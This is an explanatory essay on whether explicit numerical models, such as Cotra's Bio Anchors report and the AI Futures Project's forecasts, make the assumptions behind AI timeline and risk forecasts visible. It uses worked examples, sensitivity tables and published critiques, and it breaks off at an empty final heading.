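# Do explicit numbers expose hidden assumptions in debates about AI timelines and risk?

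## The question and the terms needed to follow it

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, how quickly it will improve from there, and how likely it is to do serious harm. Some forecasters offer a judgement and defend it in words. Others build an explicit model, which states the quantities behind the forecast and the rule for combining them, so that anyone can change an input and see the result. One such model is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, which estimated when AI powerful enough to transform the world would become affordable. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s.

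Researchers disagree about what such models are good for. Defenders say that everyone who talks about the future of AI relies on quantities, however vague, and that writing them down shows where people disagree and lets critics challenge one assumption at a time. Opponents think the inputs are mostly guesses, and that readers trust the result more than they would trust the guesses because the calculation makes it look like a finding. This is the laundering charge, a name taken from the subtitle of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor complain that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They are criticizing estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, but other critics say much the same about forecast dates.

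In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read AI 2027 scenario, announced that it now expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. The writer Ramez Naam argued that the charts behind such forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that the community's worst fears, once perhaps a decade away, now concern the next few years, and noted that many premises of its arguments remain hotly contested.

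### Four separate questions

The question of whether explicit numbers help combines at least four questions, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Do the numbers make assumptions visible? Epstein (2008) points out in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model, but an implicit one whose assumptions nobody can inspect. An assumption is visible if an outsider can find it, change it and run the forecast again.

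Explicit reasoning does not guarantee accurate predictions. Epstein gives the example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict the time and place of the next one. A forecaster may lay out every step and still be wrong by decades, and someone who gives no reasons may turn out to be right.

An explicit model might help two opponents in a debate find where they disagree. It might also help them settle the disagreement, which is harder. For example, they could discover that they differ only about how fast computing power will grow and still have no data to show who is right.

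Finally, most readers take no part in the argument and see only its result. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people have a strong bias towards treating a quantified risk as more valid than a qualitative one, because probabilities usually come from some grounded method. These readers are likely to learn of a model through its headline number, the single date or probability it becomes known for. For Bio Anchors that was 2052, the year by which Cotra's report gave transformative AI an even chance. The full forecast was much less definite than that single date. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that it also gave a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

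A recent episode shows why accuracy and visibility need to be judged separately. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project recorded forecasts from its explicit model of AI progress. Three months later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the pace of work at the AI company Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from that report that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. If METR's estimate is right, the model did badly on accuracy. It did better on visibility, because the group could state how surprised it should be and check the parameters for the fault, although it reached no firm conclusion about where the fault lay. METR's estimate is also open to doubt. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic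 redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, and that OpenAI, using a similar metric, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress.

### Two people who both say "about 20 years"

An invented example can carry most of the vocabulary. Suppose that AI of some specified ability will arrive once developers can afford a certain amount of computing power to train it. The forecast then needs only a division:

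years to arrival = log₁₀(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the logarithm counts orders of magnitude. The top of the fraction is therefore the number of orders of magnitude still to go, and the bottom is the number that developers cover each year. Astral Codex Ten describes the corresponding step in Bio Anchors as "simple division".

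"Compute" means effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. A developer who doubles the computing power and finds an algorithm that needs half as much computing power for the same result has four times the effective compute. Astral Codex Ten cites estimates by the research group Epoch that computing power grows about 3.6-fold a year and efficiency about 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows roughly 10.7-fold a year.

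The model has two parameters, or adjustable numbers, which are the gap and the growth factor. Person A thinks the gap is 6 orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) and that effective compute doubles each year. Person B thinks the gap is 14 orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred trillion) and that effective compute grows fivefold each year. Dividing the gap in orders of magnitude by the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor gives the number of years. That is 6 ÷ 0.301 for A and 14 ÷ 0.699 for B, both about 20 years. If A and B compared only dates, they would conclude that they agreed, even though they disagree about both parameters.

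Now suppose that someone measures the growth factor.

| | If growth is 2x a year | If growth is 3x a year | If growth is 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A (gap of 6) | 20 years | 13 years | 9 years |
| Person B (gap of 14) | 47 years | 29 years | 20 years |

At 5x, A has to lower their forecast to about 9 years, and B can keep theirs. At 2x, A can keep their forecast, and B has to raise theirs to 47 years. In the middle column, both have to change their forecasts, in opposite directions, so a measurement they both accept turns their agreement into a difference of about 17 years. A reader could have predicted this from the four parameters, but not from the two dates.

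The growth factor is what forecasters call a crux, a question whose answer would change a debater's conclusion. A third person who accepts A's gap and B's growth factor will estimate 9 years, less than half of A's figure. Yet A and this third person disagree only about the growth factor, which they can look up in a few years.

Two experts can also give the same forecast of risk while holding different beliefs. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, splits an expert's view of catastrophe into three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert with 0.25, 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 0.25. So does an expert with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 of ignorance, because the ratio of evidence for and against is still one to three. The first expert has largely ruled catastrophe out, while the second has hardly any evidence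 either way. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both cannot tell them apart. Lohn proposes asking two more questions, about how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. His case qualifies the example above, because it shows that an explicit number can still leave out how much the expert knows.

### Ranges in place of single values

Persons A and B each wrote down one value per parameter. A more careful forecaster would write a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value. Person C cannot choose between A and B, so C treats every gap from 6 to 14 as equally likely and spreads the growth factor evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 2x to 5x.

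To get from those ranges to a date, C can run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a gap and a growth factor at random, does the division, records the answer and repeats this many thousands of times. C's middle result is again 20 years, but one run in ten gives less than about 13 years and one in ten gives more than about 32. No run gives less than 8 years because C allowed no gap below 6 and no growth above 5x, so that minimum is not a discovery about AI.

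A forecaster can also use a simulation to see what follows if a new report is true. Lifland and colleagues kept the parameter distributions of their much larger model and discarded every simulated run that failed to match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the remaining runs, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They published their all-things-considered forecasts separately. Such a forecast is what a person believes after adjusting the model's output for whatever the model leaves out, so showing that the model is wrong does not necessarily show that the forecast is wrong.

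Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs or the structure of a model to see which change moves the result most. In the example, widening the gap from 6 to 14 multiplies the answer by 2.3, and so does slowing growth from 5x to 2x, so the two parameters deserve equal attention. Suppose good records then narrow growth to between 4x and 5x. Varying growth within that range changes the answer by only about 16%, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the gap. Epstein counts sensitivity analysis among the advantages of explicit models and says he does not see how anyone could do it with an implicit one. The results depend on the ranges chosen, however, and an analyst who is too sure of a parameter will give it too narrow a range and underestimate its effect.

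### Time horizon and takeoff

Many recent forecasts start from what AI systems can do rather than from the compute that goes into them. These forecasts often use the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated that the leading models at the time had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes, and found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

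To measure an AI system's time horizon, evaluators time human experts on a set of tasks, fit a curve to the system's success rate as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for two hours or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

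Two further cautions apply to forecasts that use time horizons. First, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, concludes that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Second, benchmark results may not carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's 80% horizon of about 4 hours for a leading model in early 2026 with company data on real internal work, where he finds 80% success at around 9 minutes for Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes for OpenAI. The tasks differ and were timed in different ways, so the contrast does not prove METR's measurement wrong, but a forecaster who applies benchmark results to the workplace has to state that assumption.

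Takeoff is the transition from AI that does a substantial part of human cognitive work to AI that does all of it and more. Its speed is a separate question from its starting date. Two forecasters can agree that takeoff will begin in 2030 but disagree about whether it will last six months or fifteen years, and governments would have much less time to react in the first case.

### What the example leaves open

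The division doesn't show where the 6 or the 14 came from. A forecaster can extrapolate the growth factor, rightly or wrongly, from past records of spending, chip prices and training methods, but the gap depends on how much compute a machine that nobody has built will need.

Some people fill that blank with a prior, the probability they assign before seeing the evidence. People with different priors tend to converge when there is plenty of evidence, but when there is very little, their final estimates mostly reflect their priors. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this happens in forecasts of extinction from AI. Other people borrow a figure from biology, by assuming that the machine needs about as many computations as a human brain and then assuming how many computations a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor call such assumptions far more tenuous than those behind estimates of asteroid risk,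 which scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Borrowing from biology goes back to at least 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec projected strong AI for about 2010. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) opens his attack on the practice with Moravec's projection.

Person B can now ask A "why six?", which nobody had a reason to ask when A said only "about 20 years". But if A can only reply that six seemed about right, critics can fairly object that using it in a calculation has not made it any better justified, and that a reader who sees only the result will not know this.

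A and B both accepted the formula, so they also share its assumptions that compute is the only thing missing and that it grows steadily. If what is missing is an idea that nobody has had yet, both are wrong in the same way, and comparing their values for the gap and the growth factor cannot reveal the error.

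## How the Bio Anchors report turned guesses into a date

Persons A and B could not say where their 6 and their 14 came from. Most of the Bio Anchors report is an attempt to explain where the numbers in a real forecast come from. According to Astral Codex Ten, Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist foundation, asked Cotra, a senior researcher there, when human-level AI would arrive. She chose to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) pictures a single trained system that raises economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

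For each year up to 2100, the model compares the compute that such a system would need with the compute that some developer could afford. It has four components. The first, which took up most of the report, is the compute needed with 2020 algorithms. The second is algorithmic progress, which lowers that requirement each year. The other two are falling prices and growing budgets, which raise the amount of compute a developer can buy. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the approach is appealing because compute is a concrete quantity that can stand in for the vaguer question of when the technology will arrive.

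Cotra used a single estimate of how much computation developers could afford in each year, but a very wide distribution for how much they would need. The model's probability for a year is the share of that distribution below the affordable amount.

### From a brain to a training run

Bio Anchors measures computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, with a range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁶. Biologists can count synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) and estimate how often each one fires (0.1 to 2 times a second), but nobody can observe how much arithmetic one firing is equivalent to.

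She then multiplied by ten, to allow for human designs being worse than evolved brains. Human-made devices tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, which suggests a larger factor. But she also had reasons to choose a smaller one. AI systems that used about as much compute as a bee's brain seemed to her roughly as sophisticated as a bee, and a useful system would not need every skill that humans evolved. She used her judgement to weigh these considerations and settled on ten.

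A network that does 10¹⁶ FLOP a second would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable connections if it kept the proportions of existing networks. The cost of training it is then:

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows as the number of connections raised to the power 0.8. Published experiments, all on networks far smaller than the one she had in mind, had given exponents from 0.37 to 1.39.

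The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, was her biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. (It is unrelated to METR's time horizon.) A next-word prediction can be checked almost at once, but training a system to learn new skills as efficiently as a person might require a far longer horizon. Cotra reasons that evolution produced this ability by selecting among whole lives, so telling which of two systems learns better could take months or years of their experience. The horizon could be shorter if engineers reward promising steps along the way or break long tasks into short ones, or if some skills learned on tasks lasting minutes carry over to tasks lasting days.

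In one side calculation, Cotra assumed that a fixed share of the training goes to tasks lasting one second, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much computation. Cotra thought that differing intuitions about the horizon explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

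She could not choose a value, so she divided the range "somewhat arbitrarily" into three hypotheses: a short horizon of up to 17 minutes, a medium one of up to about 12 days, and a long one of up to 32 years. The hypotheses are otherwise the same, but their median compute requirements are 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP. The choice of horizon alone can therefore change the median requirement by a factor of ten million.

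### Childhood, the genome and evolution

Cotra added three estimates that borrow from biology in other ways, though she had investigated them less.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while a person grows up. A billion seconds, or about 32 years, at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only ten times what went into AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft. But machines learn much less efficiently than children. The language model GPT-3, for example, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. Cotra therefore multiplied the total by about a thousand, a factor she also chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

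The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than through all possible brains. It gives the network only as many connections as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but still assumes that the network needs as much computation to run as the brain and has a long horizon. Cotra objected that a mouse's genome is about as big as a human's, so on this view a system that learns an unfamiliar video game in an hour should have cost only about $2.25 million to train, yet nobody had built one despite various attempts.

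For the evolution anchor, she estimated all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, doing 10,000 FLOP a second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes 10⁴¹ FLOP. She believed that engineers could manage with less computation, because natural populations were larger than the search required and survival is a noisy test of ability. But she didn't lower the figure, partly because it would then have fallen below the long-horizon estimate, which would be odd for a hypothesis that assumes less efficient training. She had also probably left some computation out, and she called keeping the figure "an easy fudge" to make up for that.

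| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median need in 2020, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's running cost, connections limited by genome size | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
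| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime figure includes one more correction. Cotra reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP, the size of the AlphaStar run, were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She set the probability of a requirement that low to zero and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

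### Where the weights came from

An anchor's weight is the probability that it correctly describes the least compute that would be enough. Cotra started with the two anchors that require the most compute. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would work, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would. She then judged the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors one at a time, and their weights added up to 65%. She got the other two weights by subtraction, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor.

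She did not claim much precision for any of this. She wrote that dividing the probability among the anchors was "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She thought 25% for "none of these" was defensible, and could see how someone might put the chance of "long horizon or cheaper" closer to a third than to her own 80%.

### From compute to a year

Cotra extrapolated the price of compute from past prices. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price would halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, up from about $1 million for AlphaStar, and that cost to double about every two years until it levelled off at 1% of the largest economy's output. She chose this limit by comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

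Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had the least support of the four components, and it later proved to be her largest error. Researchers had found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image classification halved every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress on a system that did not exist. She assumed a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total gain at between two and five orders of magnitude. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", she wrote in a note that Astral Codex Ten quotes, and added that she had spent less time on this than on the other three components.

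| Input | Cotra's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the genome | 750 million bytes | Measured |
| Computation in the brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | Judged, from measured synapse counts |
| Penalty for human design | 10 times | Judged |
| Connections in the network | 3 × 10¹⁴ | Extrapolated from existing networks |
| Growth in examples needed | Connections to the power 0.8 | Extrapolated from experiments |
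| Horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | Judged |
| Lifetime multiplier | About 1,000 | Judged |
| Computation over evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | Judged, from rough population estimates |
| Weights on the anchors | 5% to 30% | Judged |
| Algorithmic progress | Need halves every 2 to 3.5 years | Judged, with a measured trend as starting point |
| Price of compute | Halves every 2.5 years | Extrapolated |
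| Largest training budget | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years | Extrapolated to 2025, judged after that |
| Limits on progress, prices and spending | Various | Judged |

The only purely measured number in the table, the size of the genome, affects one anchor with a weight of 10%.

A simplified copy of the model can show how these inputs become dates. For convenience, each anchor gets a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on Cotra's median, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, though her own curves differ in width and shape. The largest economy starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year. The compute needed halves every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, every 3 years for the short-horizon and genome anchors and every 2 years for the rest, until it reaches each anchor's limit.

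In 2025 a developer can spend $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2031 this rises to about 2 × 10²⁸, and the copy gives a 12% chance that this is enough. Half of that chance comes from the short-horizon anchor and most of the rest from the lifetime anchor. The chance passes 50% in 2048 and reaches 55% by 2052, when the short- and medium-horizon anchors contribute 18 and 19 percentage points. It reaches 80% in 2100. The 2031 and 2100 figures are close to Cotra's 10% and almost 80%, but the copy reaches 50% four years before her 2052. This is probably mostly because her trends slow gradually as they near their limits, while the copy's trends keep growing at their full rate until they reach the limits and then stop.

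The copy also shows why the forecast reaches only 80% by 2100. Ten of the missing 20 percentage points are the weight on "none of these", because Cotra assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. Nearly all the rest come from the chance that training would still be too expensive under the evolution and long-horizon anchors.

### Moving weight between the anchors

Here is what happens in the copy when a reader changes only the weights. "None of these" keeps its 10% throughout.

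| Change to the weights | First year with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| No change | 2048 |
| 20 points from medium horizon to short | 2044 |
| 20 points from medium horizon to long | 2053 |
| 20 points from short horizon to long | 2057 |
| All 90 points on the short horizon | 2037 |
| All 90 points on the long horizon | 2066 |
| "Long horizon or cheaper" cut from 80% to a third, the rest moved to evolution | 2071 |

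Moving a fifth of the total weight changes the median by four to nine years, a small shift for a forecast this uncertain, because each anchor's curve is wide enough to overlap with its neighbours. But someone who is sure about the horizon, meaning how long a system must act before it gets useful feedback, gets a very different answer. That assumption alone separates the dates 2037 and 2066, and in 2020 no measurement could settle it.

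The last row uses the probability that Cotra could see someone choosing, and reduces the five anchors that require less compute in proportion. This delays the median by 23 years, which gives some support to critics who call the date a product of her intuitions.

### What the date meant, and what readers could change

The report gives an even chance that by 2052 some developer could afford the final training run and would be willing to pay for it. Transformative AI could come later than that, because developers also need data, training environments and reliable systems, and a regulator or a catastrophe could halt the research. It could also come sooner if someone found a cheaper route, or if a system with very uneven abilities transformed the economy before any system matched humans across the board. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out, and her overall median was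 2050. She thought plausible medians ranged from 2040 to 2080. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, defends the method while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms of it.

Along with the date, Cotra published a Python notebook that generates the compute distributions and a template spreadsheet that turns them into probabilities by year. Readers can change the weights in the spreadsheet, shift any anchor up or down by orders of magnitude, and adjust the trends in prices, spending and algorithms, as well as the limits on those trends. She also published her own best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions, and the data behind the price trends. The organisation Ought helped her connect the model to Elicit, a forecasting platform it had built, so that readers could see what values other people had entered.

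*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced Cotra's figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress with predictions from a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Using the median predictions of the superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier tournaments) lowered the chance that developers could afford the training run by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did but far smaller budgets, putting the cost of the largest training run at $35 million rather than her $1 billion. The tournament had no question about the compute needed in 2020, so the paper kept her anchors and weights, the part of the model that relies most on judgment.

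Cotra released the report as a draft in September 2020. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs. She also asked readers not to spread it in a "low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting only its key charts on Facebook or Twitter.

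## The case for writing the numbers down

Advocates of explicit models accept that many of the inputs are guesses. They argue that people who refuse to write their guesses down still make them, and that nobody, including those people, can check unwritten guesses.

### Acting on a forecast that nobody has stated

In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, Alexander (2013) describes a probability class in which the teacher asked a student to suppose that a computer had a 5% chance of breaking down each month. The student refused to put any number on it, because it might break down or it might not. Alexander replies that even if the true figure is 20%, the invented 5% conveys the knowledge that computers don't usually break down in any given month, which "it might or it might not" leaves out.

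People also have to act whether or not they give a number. Someone who starts ten years of training for a profession is betting that AI will not take it over first. Karnofsky, in *Bayesian Mindset*, suggests a way to make such beliefs explicit. He imagines a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030. He would not pay $80 for it, and he would not sell it for $20, so his probability must be between 20% and 80%. He can start from 50% and revise that as he learns more.

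AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a whole forecast. The group forms its view of the future by weighing many arguments and trends, and it sees a model as a way to do this openly instead of "implicitly and all in our head".

Karnofsky hopes that numbers would also separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. He describes a debate in Congress in which one side spoke of families in need and the other of the wages of future generations. He could not tell whether they disagreed about what the spending would do or about whom it was most important to help. It can be just as unclear why two people disagree about slowing down AI research. One may think a disaster is more likely than the other does, or they may agree on the odds but disagree about how much risk the benefits justify.

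### Beliefs that have to fit together

In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so anyone who accepts both dates needs to explain the 69 years between them. A forecaster who calculates both dates from one model has to include a cause for the delay, such as regulation or slow adoption, and a critic can then ask whether it would delay full automation by 69 years.

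Alexander's main example comes from medicine. Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it will test positive. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors estimate about 80%.

Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and has to guess. If she guesses 3%, the same calculation gives about 20%, and if she guesses 0.3%, it gives about 2%. Both answers are much closer to the truth than 80%. So a doctor who makes up one number and does the arithmetic properly can get closer to the truth than a doctor who guesses the answer by feel.

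### Finding the input that matters

In the comments on Alexander's essay, one reader argued that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to do a sensitivity analysis. Alexander agreed that doing one was better, but shared another reader's worry that a strict rule would discourage people from using numbers at all. A third reader proposed a quick version, making up the numbers more than once and distrusting the result if it changes too much.

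The AI Futures Project says its models have helped it decide which arguments deserve the most attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had used Cotra's Bio Anchors report in this way several years earlier. He read it many times and replaced the settings in her spreadsheet with values he found more plausible. Some of his disagreements with her barely changed the forecast date for transformative AI. The one that changed it most was about how much compute transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, so he set the others aside and wrote about that.

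### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asks readers to imagine that in 2016 a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs). AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so in this scenario their developers could use 10³⁵. Kokotajlo asks what people could build with that much compute, and then how likely it is that transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020.

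He offers five projects of his own:

| Project | What it does with the extra compute |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Trains a game-playing network the size of a human brain on 30,000 video games and the text of the internet |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Trains a language model nearly a million times larger than GPT-3, then breeds teams of its copies that divide up long tasks |
| Crystal Nights | Simulates a world of evolving creatures and selects them for intelligence |
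| Skunkworks | Runs more detailed engineering simulations, each with a million times more compute, and searches through designs automatically |
| Neuromorph | Simulates brains based loosely on a scan, and adjusts them over 100,000 generations |

The sums are rough but open to inspection. For Neuromorph, Kokotajlo uses a detailed model of the neuron to estimate that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, or about 10²⁵ FLOP for a year of simulated life. A hundred thousand generations of a hundred thousand brains then take 10³⁵ FLOP. Crystal Nights is harder to fit within that limit. Cotra had estimated that repeating evolution would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the engineers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo thinks they might manage it, for example by starting with large-brained land animals and rewarding them for solving puzzles.

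One reviewer thought the exercise assumed that developers would soon have a trillion times more compute. Kokotajlo replied in *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* that he assumed no such thing and was working within Cotra's framework. The fairy is a way to ask for one number in that framework, the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP or less would have been enough with 2020 methods. Cotra's projections of prices, budgets and algorithms then turn the answer into a date. Kokotajlo has said that when he uses her model, he replaces the six anchors with his own distribution for the compute needed, although the anchors influence it.

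Cotra's distribution implies an answer of about 50%, as does the simplified copy of her model in the previous section, which puts half its probability at or below 10³⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo's own reasoning gave him 99%, because he could hardly imagine a world in which all five projects failed. He lowered this to 90% to allow for what he had missed and for the judgment of people who disagreed with him.

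Suppose a reader answers 80%. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* moves 30 percentage points of probability from above 10³⁵ FLOP to below it and spreads them in proportion to what is already there, which multiplies every probability below the line by 80/50, or 1.6. The 30% chance that Cotra's model gave by a little after 2040 becomes 48%, so the median moves about ten years earlier. The same change to the simplified copy moves its median from 2048 to 2039, and an answer of 90% moves it to 2038. Kokotajlo considers the method conservative because it leaves a sudden drop in probability at exactly 10³⁵ FLOP, and a smoother curve would put more probability on lower compute requirements.

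His critics could now challenge particular steps. One reader found an error in the running cost of the language model, and Kokotajlo thanked him. The AI researcher Rohin Shah asked why nobody had done the equivalent of Neuromorph for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's own figures, simulating a hundred generations of a hundred worms, each living for a day, would cost about $3 in computing. Kokotajlo answered that worms might be much harder to simulate per neuron than humans, and that Neuromorph was the weakest of his five projects, though he still gave it more than an even chance. Neither wanted to read the research on worms to find out who was right.

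A more general complaint was that the five projects describe their inputs and leave the reader to imagine the results. Kokotajlo admitted that he had not argued in any detail that the projects would succeed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that his main improvement on Bio Anchors was to throw out the anchors and use his own estimate of the compute needed, although making that estimate is the hard part. The exercise does leave that part to judgment. But a reader who knows a lot about neural networks and nothing about how to estimate evolution's computation can have an opinion on whether OmegaStar would work, and can see roughly how many years that opinion would move the forecast.

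### Entering new data

Once a trend is in a model, a forecaster can update a measurement and see how the predicted date changes. The AI Futures Project cites a model of AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicted human-level AI in 2040 with his original settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with the newer figures the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Someone whose forecast is only in words can more easily dismiss such news.

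A forecaster can also say in advance what evidence would change the forecast. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would treat a fourfold rise in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and a twofold rise or less as evidence for longer ones. Karnofsky hopes that habits like this will build track records, so that people who make bad predictions lose credibility.

However, new data explains only some of the changes in these forecasts. When the AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 model, its median forecast for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later, mainly because the group changed how it modelled the automation of AI research. The group says these modelling improvements changed its views more than the new evidence did. Its openness let readers see which step had changed, and also that the date had moved by years without much news about AI.

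### Model output and what the forecaster believes

The AI Futures Project states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Eli Lifland, who built much of its earlier model, conceded in June 2025 that he had probably unintentionally tuned some parameters towards his existing beliefs. He still defended publishing the model because he thought it was the "least bad" model of AI timelines available. He also wanted readers to see where the dates came from and other people to criticize them or build something better.

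The forecasters don't simply adopt the output either. Each starts from the model's result with his own parameters and adjusts it to get his all-things-considered forecast. These were Lifland's figures in December 2025:

| | Model output | All-things-considered |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance that AI can do all of an AI company's coding | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90% chance of the same | 2062 | 2085 |
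| Superintelligence follows within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence follows within three years | 43% | 60% |

He moved the dates later mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had made a similar correction to the previous model, moving its date from December 2028 to 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. He made the takeoff faster because the model leaves out AI's effect on computer hardware design and production.

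Kokotajlo kept the median from his own version and widened the range in both directions. His intuition favoured earlier dates, but he mostly went with the model, even though he said his intuitions had served him well over the past decade and he had made an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, almost entirely by intuition.

The distinction between a model's output and the forecaster's all-things-considered view matters when critics attack the model. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argues that most of Yudkowsky's attack on Bio Anchors concerns assumptions the report does not make, including assumptions about how its compute estimates relate to all-things-considered timelines. This defence is fair if the forecaster published both figures and explained the difference, as Lifland did. Without the explanation, a forecaster could attribute every miss to the model and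 every success to judgment.

### Better, or only easier to criticize?

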